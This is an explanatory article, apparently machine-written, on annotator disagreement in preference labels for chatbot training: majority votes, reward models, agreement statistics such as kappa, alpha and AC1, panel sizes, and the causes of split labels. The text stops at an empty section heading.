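# Annotator disagreement: what it says about the rubric, and whether to keep minority labels

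## Why the same answer is labelled more than once

Annotator disagreement occurs when people give the same item different labels. In AI chatbot development, the item is often a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses that a language model might give. An annotator, someone the developer pays or asks to judge such responses, records which one is better. Developers train later models on these records, so when annotators disagree, the developer has to decide what to train on.

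*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes one such pair from the public dataset MultiPref. A user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response used 356 words to work through a numbered list of factors, starting with style. The other said in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference. Four people labelled each pair in MultiPref. Suppose instead that five people labelled this one, and that three chose the long response because they wanted the detail, while two chose the short one because they thought a one-line question deserved a brief answer.

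The basic reason to ask several people to label the same answer is that a single label can't show disagreement. If only one of the five annotators had been asked, chosen at random, there would have been a 60% chance of the label "long" and a 40% chance of "short", and either would have looked just like a label everybody agreed on. Many developers still collect only one label per item or don't keep the separate labels. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) observe in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* that the major public preference datasets either had one annotator per item or merged several labels into one.

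### From a label to a trained model

The work starts with a rubric, the written criteria and instructions that the developer gives to annotators. It can be one sentence ("choose the more helpful response") or many pages. Annotators apply it to thousands of preference pairs, and the developer then trains a reward model on their labels. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, its score for the quality of the response. Developers commonly train it under the Bradley-Terry model, which turns two scores into a probability:

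P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two responses. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded labels as probable as possible.

What the reward model learns from the necklace pair therefore depends on what the developer does with the five labels. The usual step is a majority vote, which turns three against two into "long is better". Taken by itself, that label pulls the two scores apart without limit, because every widening of the gap makes it more probable. A vote of five to nothing would have pulled in exactly the same way. If the developer keeps all five labels, the best fit for this pair is a probability of 60%, which means a lead of only ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. (That is the arithmetic for one pair alone. A real reward model has to fit thousands at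 once, and Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one response on disputed pairs about as firmly as on agreed ones, even after training on every label.)

Finally, the developer trains the language model to write responses that score highly. The model receives only the score, not the three-to-two vote behind it. If the longer answer also won in enough other pairs, as it did in the necklace example, the finished chatbot gives long answers to everyone, including users who would have agreed with the two annotators who preferred the shorter one.

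This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) write that developers who use it assume that each annotator has a preference, that the labelling task captures it, and that combining the labels recovers the true signal where annotators differ. They grant that these assumptions are plausible when one response is clearly better, but the necklace pair is a harder case.

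### Three causes, one letter

A split can come from annotator error, from a rubric or prompt that leaves the case open, or from a real difference of opinion. One of the two people who chose the short necklace answer may have been tired, skimmed the long response and missed the useful part. For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation teams. When the interviewees talked about errors, they mostly meant honest mistakes from fatigue or from shortcuts, such as going by keywords instead of reading the text.

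An annotator may also read every word and still disagree with her colleagues because the rubric asked only for the more "helpful" response. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take helpful to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. She then answered a different question from her colleagues, and may have answered it well. The prompt can also leave out something annotators need. A person who asks about necklaces may want a quick verdict or a shopping guide, and not say which. Harvey and colleagues call a gap in the instructions "ambiguity" and a gap in the item "impossibility". They separate the two because a team fixes ambiguity by rewriting its instructions, and handles impossibility by re-processing or dropping the item.

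She may also have understood the rubric as its author meant it and prefer short answers. In that case, asking her to be more careful would not change her label. Annotators can differ in this way over much more than length. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental-health AI, attributes the disagreement it documents to differing frameworks and norms rather than to the experts' demographics.

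In each of these cases, the dataset records the same label, B. A developer who looks only at the tally can't tell whether to retrain the annotator, rewrite the rubric or leave the label alone. A wrong guess also causes harm. Harvey and colleagues cite earlier research which found that annotation managers often treated all low agreement as error and rejected large numbers of annotators, who then weren't paid. If the instructions were at fault, the next group of annotators would have the same problem. Full agreement doesn't prove that the labels are good either, since five people can misread a vague instruction in the same way.

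A single disagreement can also have more than one cause. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of work on annotator disagreement, notes that readings of an ambiguous text can vary systematically with who the annotators are, so the split reflects both an unclear item and a difference between people. And some labels reflect hardly any opinion. In one dataset that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, the same annotator rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The annotator had to enter some number, and it would be odd to call these ratings either considered views or misreadings of the rubric.

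A forced choice also hides whether the annotator minded the losing response at all. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 Malaysian participants judge each response separately as acceptable or not, with three responses and three participants per prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), two or more responses each won approval from at least two of the three participants. The study is small, and its prompts deliberately covered matters where cultural or regional background might count, so the 79% is not an estimate for preference data in general. Still, the result is a reason not to read "A is better" as "B is bad". Some three-to-two splits may come from five people who would have been content with either answer.

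Telling these cases apart requires information beyond the label, such as the annotator's stated reason or the label she gives the same item some weeks later.

### Applying a rule or reporting a view

Whether a minority label (one that differs from most annotators' label for the same item) is a mistake depends on what the developer asked the annotators to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of request in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. In rule-based labelling, which they call "prescriptive", annotators apply the standard in the guidelines even if they disagree with it. In own-view labelling, which they call "descriptive", annotators report their own judgment. For hate speech, rule-based annotators decide whether a post meets the stated criteria, and own-view annotators say whether they personally feel it is hateful. A company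 training a model to enforce its content policy needs rule-based labels, while a researcher studying how beliefs about hate speech vary needs own-view labels. Röttger and colleagues consider neither kind inherently better.

The choice changes what the necklace split means. Suppose the rubric contains the rule "where two responses give the same advice, prefer the shorter", and these two do give the same advice. Then the two annotators in the minority applied the rule correctly, and a majority vote puts the other three's mistake into the training data. If the rubric is rule-based but has no rule on length, the split shows that it needs one. Either way, there is a fault to fix, which is why Röttger and colleagues call disagreement under a rule "a call to action".

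Under own-view labelling, a three-to-two split is a result, though a very small one. The developer asked what people prefer and found that they differ. The two minority labels shouldn't be "corrected", because they record what those annotators prefer. Harvey and colleagues recommend better instructions and a refined set of labels as a remedy for subjectivity. That makes sense if the team wants to apply one standard, but it defeats the purpose if the team wants to know what people think.

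Annotators who label according to their own views still make mistakes, and these are harder to catch without a specified right answer. Röttger and colleagues concede this, and add that the common agreement scores can then measure at best how subjective a task is, and are of little use for judging how well the annotators worked or how good the dataset is.

A team has to decide before labelling starts whether annotators should give their own views or apply one shared rule, because the finished labels don't show which was intended. A team that never chose can't later declare its data a survey or a policy. Röttger and colleagues call such datasets an "undesirable middle ground" that neither records a range of beliefs one could interpret nor applies one belief consistently. A team can easily end up there by asking a question like "Which response is more helpful?", which sounds like a criterion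 but leaves each annotator to supply a definition. In an experiment by Röttger and colleagues, people who got a rule-style question with only a short definition disagreed about as much as people who gave their personal view.

Each choice has drawbacks. To write a rule, somebody must decide which belief goes into the data, and may pass over minority beliefs. No rubric foresees every case, so annotators still have to use personal judgment in some of them. But the developer gets a written standard that outsiders can read and dispute. Own-view labelling has the same requirements as a survey. The developer must decide whom the annotators should represent, then recruit dozens or even hundreds of them to get a representative spread of beliefs on each item. Five are far too few, because if four people in five preferred the long necklace answer, a random group of five would still split three to two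 in its favour about one time in five.

### Two views of disagreement

The older approach assumes that each answer has one true label and treats disagreement as error. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) is its classic statement. The paper considers patient records, where observers may record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. Its method starts with a rough guess at the true answers and uses it to estimate how often each observer is wrong. It then uses these error rates to weight the observers' reports and improve the guess, repeating the cycle until the estimates settle. Unlike in a simple majority vote, two reliable observers can outweigh three unreliable ones.

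However, the method assumes that every item has a true answer. That is reasonable for many entries in a patient record. With preference pairs, it makes an annotator who always prefers brevity look like a poor judge of quality when most of the group prefers detail.

*Truth Is a Lie* (Aroyo and Welty, 2015) argues that in tasks that involve interpreting meaning, "disagreement is not noise but signal". Aroyo and Welty drew this conclusion after asking people to name the relation between two terms in medical sentences. One sentence reported that patients with severe kidney failure who received gadolinium agents showed signs of a certain disease. Some annotators chose "cause" and others "side effect", and both readings look reasonable. Nobody disagreed about a plain sentence on antibiotics as the first treatment for typhus. Disagreement could point to a vague sentence, a vague category or a careless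 worker, so they still scored annotators and marked down those who kept disagreeing with everybody.

They were also suspicious of detailed guidelines. In their experience, more precise instructions removed disagreement without raising quality, because annotators had to make choices they did not believe in. This seems to conflict with the advice to repair a rule whenever annotators split on it, but much of the conflict goes away once the purpose of the labels is fixed. A company with a content policy wants annotators to set their own opinions aside, while a team studying what a sentence conveys to readers loses information when it forces annotators to agree.

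Pavlick and Kwiatkowski later studied natural language inference, where annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. They found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings, as *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts. Careless slips alone would not produce that pattern. Plank's *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (2022) gave the phenomenon its name. She prefers "variation" because "disagreement" implies that the competing labels cannot all hold. People who cite her claim sometimes leave out its limits. She accepts a single truth where people largely agree, as on whether a picture contains a bird, counts attention slips as errors, and lists separating error from signal as an open problem.

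Xu and colleagues, including Plank, have since gone further, arguing that developers should preserve variation in preference data as an end in itself, whether or not it improves a model. Practice has changed less. Kapania, Posada and colleagues (2026) reviewed research published between 2020 and 2025 and argue that the field still treats human disagreement as technical noise because it habitually assumes there is one correct label.

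The newer view is more convincing for preference data. Zhang and colleagues found that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influence over 75% of the disagreements in two preference datasets, which is strong evidence against treating every disagreement as carelessness. But that figure combines disagreements that a clearer prompt could have prevented with differences in taste, such as a preference for short answers, that no clarification would remove. Developers still have to work out when disagreement shows that the criteria are unclear, and then decide what to do with the minority labels.

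## Collecting repeated labels and measuring disagreement

A team can explain a disagreement only if it planned for it before collecting labels. At a minimum, the team should store every label separately, with a code for the person who gave it. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) point out in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* that public benchmarks often omit these codes. Without them, nobody can tell whether forty dissenting labels came from forty people or one person.

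### How many annotators per item

In a hypothetical batch of 1,000 preference pairs with five labels each, the five annotators all agree on 500 pairs, split four to one on 280, and split three to two on 220. That makes 720 minority labels out of 5,000.

With fewer annotators, the same pairs would have looked less disputed. If a fifth of the people the developer could recruit would dissent on a given pair, a random panel of n people includes at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.8^n, which is 49% for a panel of three, 67% for five and 89% for ten. A panel of five misses this dissent about a third of the time, so some of the 500 unanimous pairs in the invented batch probably have dissenters who weren't on the panel. The developer would need 14 people per pair to raise the probability above 95%.

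Nor can five labels show how large the minority is: a four-to-one split is about as likely when one person in ten dissents (33%) as when opinion is evenly divided (31%). (The split need not come from dissent at all. If annotators slip on 5% of items, about 23% of panels of five contain at least one slip.)

More people per item also means fewer items for the same money. The 5,000 labels in the invented batch would cover one label on each of 5,000 pairs, or twenty on each of 250. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) at Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology simulated this trade-off for test sets, which developers use to find out which of two models better matches human judgment. They asked how best to divide a fixed budget of N × K labels, where N is the number of items and K is the number of labels per item.

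For each item, the simulator draws labels for the human annotators, model A and model B. The humans and model A share one distribution, so A imitates the human population perfectly. The simulator makes B worse by distorting its distribution by a chosen amount. It then scores both models against the human labels and checks whether A's lead is larger than chance would produce. The best design detects the lead with the fewest labels.

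The researchers fitted these distributions to five datasets. In Toxicity, 17,280 people labelled 107,620 social media comments. In DICES, 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety, and in D3code, 4,309 people from 21 countries judged 4,554 items for offensiveness. JobsQ1 and JobsQ3 hold the answers to two questions about 2,000 job-related tweets, with five annotators per tweet.

Two of their scoring methods matter most here. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common label matches the humans' most common label. Total variation compares the full distribution of labels by taking half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's and the humans' shares for each label. If the model splits 60/40 where humans split 80/20, the total variation is 0.2. The table gives the smallest budget at which each method detected A's lead at the usual 5%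 significance level, and the number of labels per item that gave the clearest result at that budget.

| Dataset | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| JobsQ1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| JobsQ3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

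If models are scored by accuracy, it is better to label many items than to collect many labels per item, because a majority vote discards the size of the majority. If 80% of people call a comment toxic and model B does so only 60% of the time, a hundred labels from each will nearly always produce the same verdict, and B will count as correct. Extra labels per item therefore narrow the gap between the worse model's score and the better one's, while having fewer items makes the comparison noisier. With 2,500 labels drawn from the Toxicity distribution, accuracy put A, the better model, ahead in 86% of runs at one label per comment, 70% at five and 23% at 250.

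Total variation detects B's error, but estimating the shares takes many labels. On the same budget, it put A ahead in 86% of runs with one label per comment, 78% with five, 77% with 25 and 87% with 250.

JobsQ3 is an exception to the pattern for accuracy, probably because a few labels can't reliably show which of its twelve answer options is the most common. In further simulations with unevenly used options, the best number of labels per item for accuracy rose from 1 with two options (the number in a preference pair) to 10 with five and 80 with twelve.

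Based on these results, Korn and Welty (2026) advise in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five annotators per item are often too few, that capturing the range of opinion often takes more than ten, and that a budget of about 1,000 labels can be enough. An earlier study by the same group, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), also found that collecting as many as 100 labels per item could give more reproducible results than collecting fewer per item at the same total cost.

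However, at 120 labels per item, 1,000 labels cover only about eight comments, which may be enough to separate two simulated models but can't represent everything people post. The preference for large panels also depends on the statistic, since the confidence intervals for total variation tended to be narrowest at ten labels per item or fewer. The researchers could not afford to check their results on newly collected labels.

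*Forest vs Tree* treated every label as independent, although in practice one annotator labels many items and brings the same habits to each. In their follow-up study, Pandita and colleagues therefore resampled real labels. When they kept each batch of 20 Toxicity comments together with the people who had labelled it, the number of labels needed to detect a difference in accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. On DICES, detecting a difference in accuracy took 5,000 labels whether or not they tracked the annotators. With tracking and a smaller gap between the models, even 50,000 were not enough.

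These studies concern test sets and don't show how many labels per pair a developer needs to train a reward model. For the invented batch, they suggest that five labels per pair are more than a test of majority-vote accuracy needs, but too few to measure how annotators split on any one pair.

### Which items get extra labels

A team can save money by adding labels only where the first ones conflict. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes such a scheme for a public dataset used to train reward models. Three people scored each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4, and the team recruited two more if the scores differed by more than 2 points. Responses had 3.41 annotators on average, so roughly one in five got the extra two.

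When five annotators decide between two options by majority vote, labeling can stop if the first three agree, because the other two can't outvote them. This is why *Dynamic Allocation of Crowd Contributions for Sentiment Analysis* (2016), a study of tweets about the US presidential election, found that using three annotators and adding two only when they disagreed performed exactly as well as always using five.

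The scheme loses minority labels. In the invented batch, the first three labels would match on all 500 unanimous pairs, about 40% of the pairs that split four to one, and about 10% of the pairs that split three to two. The team would stop early on about 634 pairs and buy 3,732 labels instead of 5,000. All 1,000 majority labels would stay the same, but 134 of the 500 disputed pairs would look unanimous. A team that wants to know how much people disagree should also collect all five labels on a random sample of pairs, whatever the first three labels were.

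### Repeats, ties, skips and reasons

To check whether an annotator gives the same answer twice, the team has to show her some items again, preferably after she has forgotten her first answer. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their choices after three days without seeing their earlier ones. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), in which annotators rated how similar two responses were, used a long delay and also reversed the order of the responses, so that a habit of favouring the first response would show up as a changed answer. The study also included catch items, which were pairs of identical responses that an attentive annotator should give the top similarity score. Annotators did so in 46 of 48 cases.

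The team also has to decide whether to allow ties. Without them, five annotators who have no preference and pick at random will split three to two 62.5% of the time. A tie option removes this problem, but it also lets hurried annotators avoid making a choice, and the standard Bradley-Terry model doesn't handle ties.

A graded scale is a useful compromise. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had five options, from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better". When they repeated the task, they stayed on the same side for 73.9% of their "much better" choices and 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones. With only 75 comparisons, the gap could be chance, but slight preferences are plausibly less stable. The study used only the strong preferences to test its models.

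A skip needs its own code, separate from a tie. An annotator may skip an item because she can't judge it or because the rules tell her to, as when Wang and colleagues asked annotators to skip anything containing personal information. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when a chatbot should apply a user's remembered preferences, let annotators mark "uncertain" separately from finding no reply acceptable. Its agreement figures for the replies exclude five of 400 situations because at least one of the two annotators was uncertain. Excluding so few makes little difference, but if annotators skip many of the hardest items, the agreement score on the rest will overstate agreement on the full dataset.

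A written reason is the most direct evidence of why someone chose a label, but it takes the most time to collect. Choosing from a short list is quicker. Annotators in *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) chose among "more helpful", "more accurate", "more concise", "less harmful" and "other". For the necklace pair, the developer would learn quite a lot from whether an annotator chose "more helpful" or "more concise". In that study, however, the link between the chosen reason and agreement narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055). Reading behaviour was more informative. Annotators who agreed re-read more often, while those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often. A list also can't capture reasons its author didn't think of, so it makes sense to ask annotators for a sentence in their own words on at least a sample of items.

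### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. With five annotators, the team compares every two labels on the same item, which makes ten comparisons. All ten match if the vote was unanimous, six match after a four-to-one split, and four match after a three-to-two split. For the invented batch, this gives

(500 × 1 + 280 × 0.6 + 220 × 0.4) / 1,000 = 0.756

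Some of that agreement would occur even if nobody read the responses, since two people tossing coins match half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (p_a − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_a is raw agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. To find p_e for two annotators, multiply their shares for each label and add up the products. If both use "A" and "B" equally often, p_e is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. With that value, kappa for the invented batch is (0.756 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.51. (Cohen defined kappa for two annotators. With five, the same formula works on the pooled labels.)

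A kappa of 0.51 could describe quite different batches. Raw agreement would also be 0.756 if 610 pairs split four to one, or if about 407 split three to two, with the rest unanimous in each case. A team should therefore publish the count of each split next to kappa.

Kappa also depends on how common each label is. If two annotators agree on 80 of 100 responses, kappa is lower when both mark most responses as safe than when both use "safe" and "unsafe" equally often.

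| Set | Both "safe" | Only the first "safe" | Only the second "safe" | Both "unsafe" | Raw agreement | p_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 40 | 10 | 10 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Mostly safe | 75 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.745 | 0.22 |

In the mostly safe set, each annotator calls 85 responses safe, so chance agreement is 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.745. The observed agreement of 0.80 is only slightly higher, so kappa drops to (0.80 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.22.

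This drop in kappa is informative, although people often treat it as a defect of the statistic. In the mostly safe set, at least one annotator marked 25 responses as unsafe, but both marked only five of them. In the balanced set, at least one marked 60 as unsafe, and both marked 40 of them. The low score is therefore appropriate if the labels are meant to find unsafe responses.

Kappa is undefined when all annotators give every item the same label. In *PairPref*, both annotators marked all 400 preferences as still valid, so raw agreement and chance agreement were both 100%, and kappa was zero divided by zero. The labels don't show whether the annotators would have recognised an invalid preference.

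Preference pairs mostly avoid this problem. If the team shuffles the order of the responses, annotators choose "A" and "B" about equally often, so chance agreement stays near 0.5 and kappa is raw agreement on a different scale.

### Scores on a scale and missing labels

Plain kappa treats every mismatch alike. On a scale from 0 to 4, it counts a 3 against a 4 as heavily as a 0 against a 4. Quadratic-weighted kappa instead gives each mismatch a weight that grows with the square of the distance:

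weighted kappa = 1 − (sum of w × observed share) / (sum of w × share expected by chance)

w = (i − j)² / (k − 1)²

Here i and j are the two scores, k is the number of points on the scale, and the sums run over all combinations of scores. On a five-point scale, a difference of one gets a weight of 1/16 and a difference of four gets a weight of 1.

Wang and colleagues used this version for HelpSteer2. In their first round, agreement was 0.465 for helpfulness and 0.169 for coherence. The later figures are higher, partly because the team had removed labels that disagreed by then. The low coherence figure may have the same cause as the low kappa in the mostly safe set. Responses in the finished dataset averaged 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so annotators had few incoherent ones to agree about.

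Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average difference between two labels on the same item, with items weighted by their number of labels. D_e is the average difference between two labels drawn from anywhere in the dataset. For plain categories, the difference is 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch. For numerical scores, it is the squared distance, and for ranked options it depends on how many labels lie between the two ranks. In the invented batch, D_o is 0.244 and D_e is about 0.5, so alpha is also 0.51.

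Alpha can use any item with at least two labels, whoever gave them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* uses alpha because not everybody had rated everything, and uses its ordinal form because the ratings were on a five-point scale. Wang and colleagues said they chose Cohen's kappa over alpha because their roughly 1,000 annotators rarely shared sets of samples. This is a weak reason, because alpha doesn't require the same people to label the same items.

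### When the measures point in different directions

Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two annotators and two labels, it is

AC1 = (p_a − p_g) / (1 − p_g), with p_g = 2π(1 − π)

where π is the average of the two annotators' shares of "yes" labels. In the balanced set above, AC1 equals kappa, at 0.60. In the mostly safe set, p_g is 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.255, and AC1 is 0.73 where kappa was 0.22.

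The argument for AC1 is that kappa can be low for careful annotators merely because one label is common. But AC1 can be misleadingly high when annotators are careless. Two annotators who read nothing and each call a random 85% of responses safe would agree about 74.5% of the time, giving them a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of about 0.66.

*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) gives a real case in which the two diverged. Im and a colleague independently labelled 120 episodes from tau2-bench, a benchmark in which AI agents handle requests from simulated customers of an airline or a shop. One question was whether the agent had complied with the company's policy. The annotators had planned to meet once if agreement was low, and it was. They decided that an episode counts as compliant if its final state complies, even if the agent made and corrected a mistake on the way. Then they independently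 answered the question again for all 120 episodes.

| Policy compliance | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the meeting | 0.650 | 0.317 | 0.315 |
| After the meeting | 0.742 | 0.306 | 0.595 |

Both annotators now called more episodes compliant. Calculated from the published figures, chance agreement rose from about 0.49 to 0.63 under kappa's method and fell from about 0.49 to 0.36 under AC1's. AC1 nearly doubled after the meeting while kappa showed no improvement, so the meeting's apparent effect depends on which statistic is reported.

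The counts are easier to interpret than either coefficient. The two annotators agreed on 78 episodes before the meeting and 89 after it. In the second round, at least one of them saw a violation in about 44 episodes, but both did in only about 13. They agreed more often overall but still often disagreed about which episodes broke the policy. Im decided before the study to report AC1 alongside kappa, which is good practice because a team that chooses its coefficient afterwards can pick the one that makes agreement look higher.

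### Agreement on a wrong label

None of these measures can detect an error that the annotators share. Ibrahim, Bessghaier and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors directly in *Beyond the Keyword*. They collected 1,000 Arabic posts containing the word *qalaq* (anxiety or worry) and asked two native speakers to sort them into six categories, such as personal distress, political concern or religious coping. The two agreed on 511 posts, with a kappa of 0.378. They then had two reviewers check all 1,000 posts against the same guidelines, whereas most teams would have accepted the 511 agreed labels and reviewed only the other 489.

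Reviewers changed 120 of the 511 labels the annotators had agreed on, or 23.5%. In 96 of these, both annotators had chosen the leftover category, "not interpretable", and the reviewers moved 57 of the 96 to political concern. The guidelines help explain this, because a news report about a worried government could fit either category. The rules for the leftover category mentioned news reports, and the definition of political concern covered worry about political events. Annotators making independent mistakes would seldom choose the same wrong category out of five, so a shared misreading is the more likely cause.

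The reviewers could also have been wrong. They had seen the first labels, and one of them proposed each answer for the other to check. Another annotator, who saw neither the first labels nor the reviewers' answers, matched the reviewed labels on only 121 of 200 posts. The 23.5% is therefore the share of agreed labels that failed one review, and the true error rate could be higher or lower. Agreement was still informative, since this annotator matched 75.5% of the labels on which the reviewers had confirmed a consensus, compared with 43.6% of those they had adjudicated.

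Those guidelines set a standard, so a reviewer could overrule two people who agreed. If the invented batch used own-view labelling, the reviewer could not overrule annotators' views, but could still find that all five had misread the prompt. In either case, reviewing only the 500 disputed pairs would miss pairs where all five made the same mistake. The team should mix in a random sample of the 500 unanimous pairs and hide the votes from the reviewer.

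## Finding out what causes the disagreement

The invented batch has 500 disputed pairs, and agreement scores don't show why annotators split on any of them. A team can start by reading the pairs and guessing the cause of each split. Reading takes little effort and suggests what to look for, but it can't confirm that annotators disagreed for the reason a reader finds most obvious.

### What disputed pairs look like

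Zhang and colleagues did this reading for MultiPref, which has roughly 10,000 preference pairs, and HelpSteer2, which has roughly 12,000. MultiPref's annotators had chosen a response or a tie and marked their preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2's annotators had scored each response separately, so the researchers inferred each annotator's preference from the two scores, counting a difference of 1 as slight and anything larger as significant. They also restored the pairs that the public release had omitted because of high disagreement.

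A pair counted as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, unless all of them had chosen a tie or a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators significantly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

The researchers developed a list of ten causes while reading 100 diverging pairs from each dataset. Three of the researchers then took 50 new pairs from each dataset and marked every cause that seemed to apply.

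| Class | Cause | What annotators disagree about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified prompt | What the user was asking for | 20% | 22% |
| Style | Verbosity | How much detail to give | 38% | 44% |
| Style | Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | Which poem or story is better | 14% | 22% |
| Style | Complexity | How much expertise to assume | 10% | 10% |
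| Refusals | Safety | Whether a safety concern justifies refusing | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | Whether the model should say it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply or refuse | Whether to answer at all | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Refuse or refuse | Which way of refusing is better | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Mistakes and broken output | Whether there is a mistake, or how much it matters | 14% | 24% |

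The columns add up to 161% and 162%, so the average diverging pair received about 1.6 causes. With only 50 pairs per dataset, the figures are rough. The 38% for verbosity in MultiPref is compatible with anything from about 25% to 51% in the full dataset. (The 5% is odd, since no whole number of pairs out of 50 makes 5%.)

The three researchers didn't always agree on the causes either. Their kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as a match. Krippendorff's alpha, with partial credit for overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62. This level of agreement is respectable for a task like this, but people who had thought hard about these categories still often explained the same disagreement differently.

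A bigger limitation is that the researchers inferred the causes from the text and didn't ask the annotators. One necklace answer is seven times as long as the other, but an annotator who chose it may have done so for a single useful sentence, and would have chosen it at half the length. The researchers also sorted only diverging pairs, so their figures don't show whether large differences in length are any rarer among pairs that everybody agreed on. They conclude that most disagreements come from individual taste rather than annotator error. That is plausible, but the frequencies show only that most diverging pairs contain a difference on which tastes could reasonably vary.

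### An unclear rubric or a difference in taste

It is hard to check whether persistent disagreement, the kind that remains when careful annotators label an item again, usually comes from an unclear rubric. Verbosity, the most common cause in both datasets, shows the difficulty. The annotators may have split three to two on the necklace pair because the rubric never ranked detail against brevity, or because three of them like detail and two don't. Both can be true, because people use their own taste where the rubric gives no guidance.

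When annotators split, it is more useful to ask whether they differ about what the rubric requires or about what they like than to ask whether a clearer rule would remove the split. The second question doesn't help, because a rule such as "prefer the shorter response" would remove the split even if the cause was pure taste.

A team can separate these causes by asking each annotator which response in the pair the rubric favours and which they would rather receive. If the five annotators give conflicting answers about the rubric, its wording is at fault. If they all say the rubric doesn't settle the matter but differ on which response they would rather receive, they understood the rubric, and the developer still has to decide whether length should count. If they agree on what the rubric requires but their original labels conflict, at least one of them wasn't following it.

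In natural language inference, annotators judge whether one sentence follows from another. *Investigating Reasons for Disagreement in Natural Language Inference* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2022) sorts the causes of their disagreements into ten categories in three broad classes. Researchers have made lists for other tasks too. *From Dissonance to Insights* (2023) compares several of these lists and finds that the broad classes largely overlap, while the detailed categories depend on the task.

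Jayaweera and Dorr (2025), in *From Disagreement to Understanding*, use a version of the inference list to separate faults in the guidelines from ambiguity in the sentences. In one example of a guideline fault, the first sentence describes somebody who is halfway to the subway when they decide to walk to work, and the second says that they wake up early and decide to walk. Annotators who place the decision before the commute see a contradiction, while those who place it during the commute think the second sentence follows. The guidelines should have specified which moment counts. They should also have specified when to assume that two sentences refer to the same person or thing, and what to do if the second sentence is a question.

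Jayaweera and Dorr's example of ambiguous content is a sentence about an organisation that hopes to bring on another 25 or 35 people when a new building opens. Some annotators think the sentence implies that there is already a waiting list, while others go strictly by what it says. Jayaweera and Dorr attribute this split to the language itself, not to the instructions.

That line is less firm than Jayaweera and Dorr suggest, because an instruction to count only what the sentence explicitly states would settle the waiting-list case too. But that instruction would discard something real about how people read, while fixing the time reference loses little, since it doesn't matter which moment counts as long as everybody uses the same one. They also acknowledge that there is no established method for telling apart disagreements that come from the text, the guidelines and the annotators. A team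 therefore has to combine several imperfect tests.

| Cause | Where minority labels collect | If the same person labels the pair again | Reasons given | After a clearer instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless slip | With certain annotators, or nowhere in particular | Usually joins the majority | Missing, or don't fit the responses | Little change |
| No real preference | On certain pairs | Changes about half the time | Vague | Split shrinks if the instruction allows a tie |
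| Rubric read differently | On certain criteria | Repeats her label | Same word, different meanings | Split shrinks |
| Information missing from the prompt | On certain prompts | Depends on what she assumes about the user | Different assumptions about the user | Split shrinks only if the instruction says what to assume |
| Difference in taste | On certain kinds of pair, with the same people on the same side | Repeats her label | Same reading, different priorities | Personal preferences stay split |

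### Clusters by item, annotator and criterion

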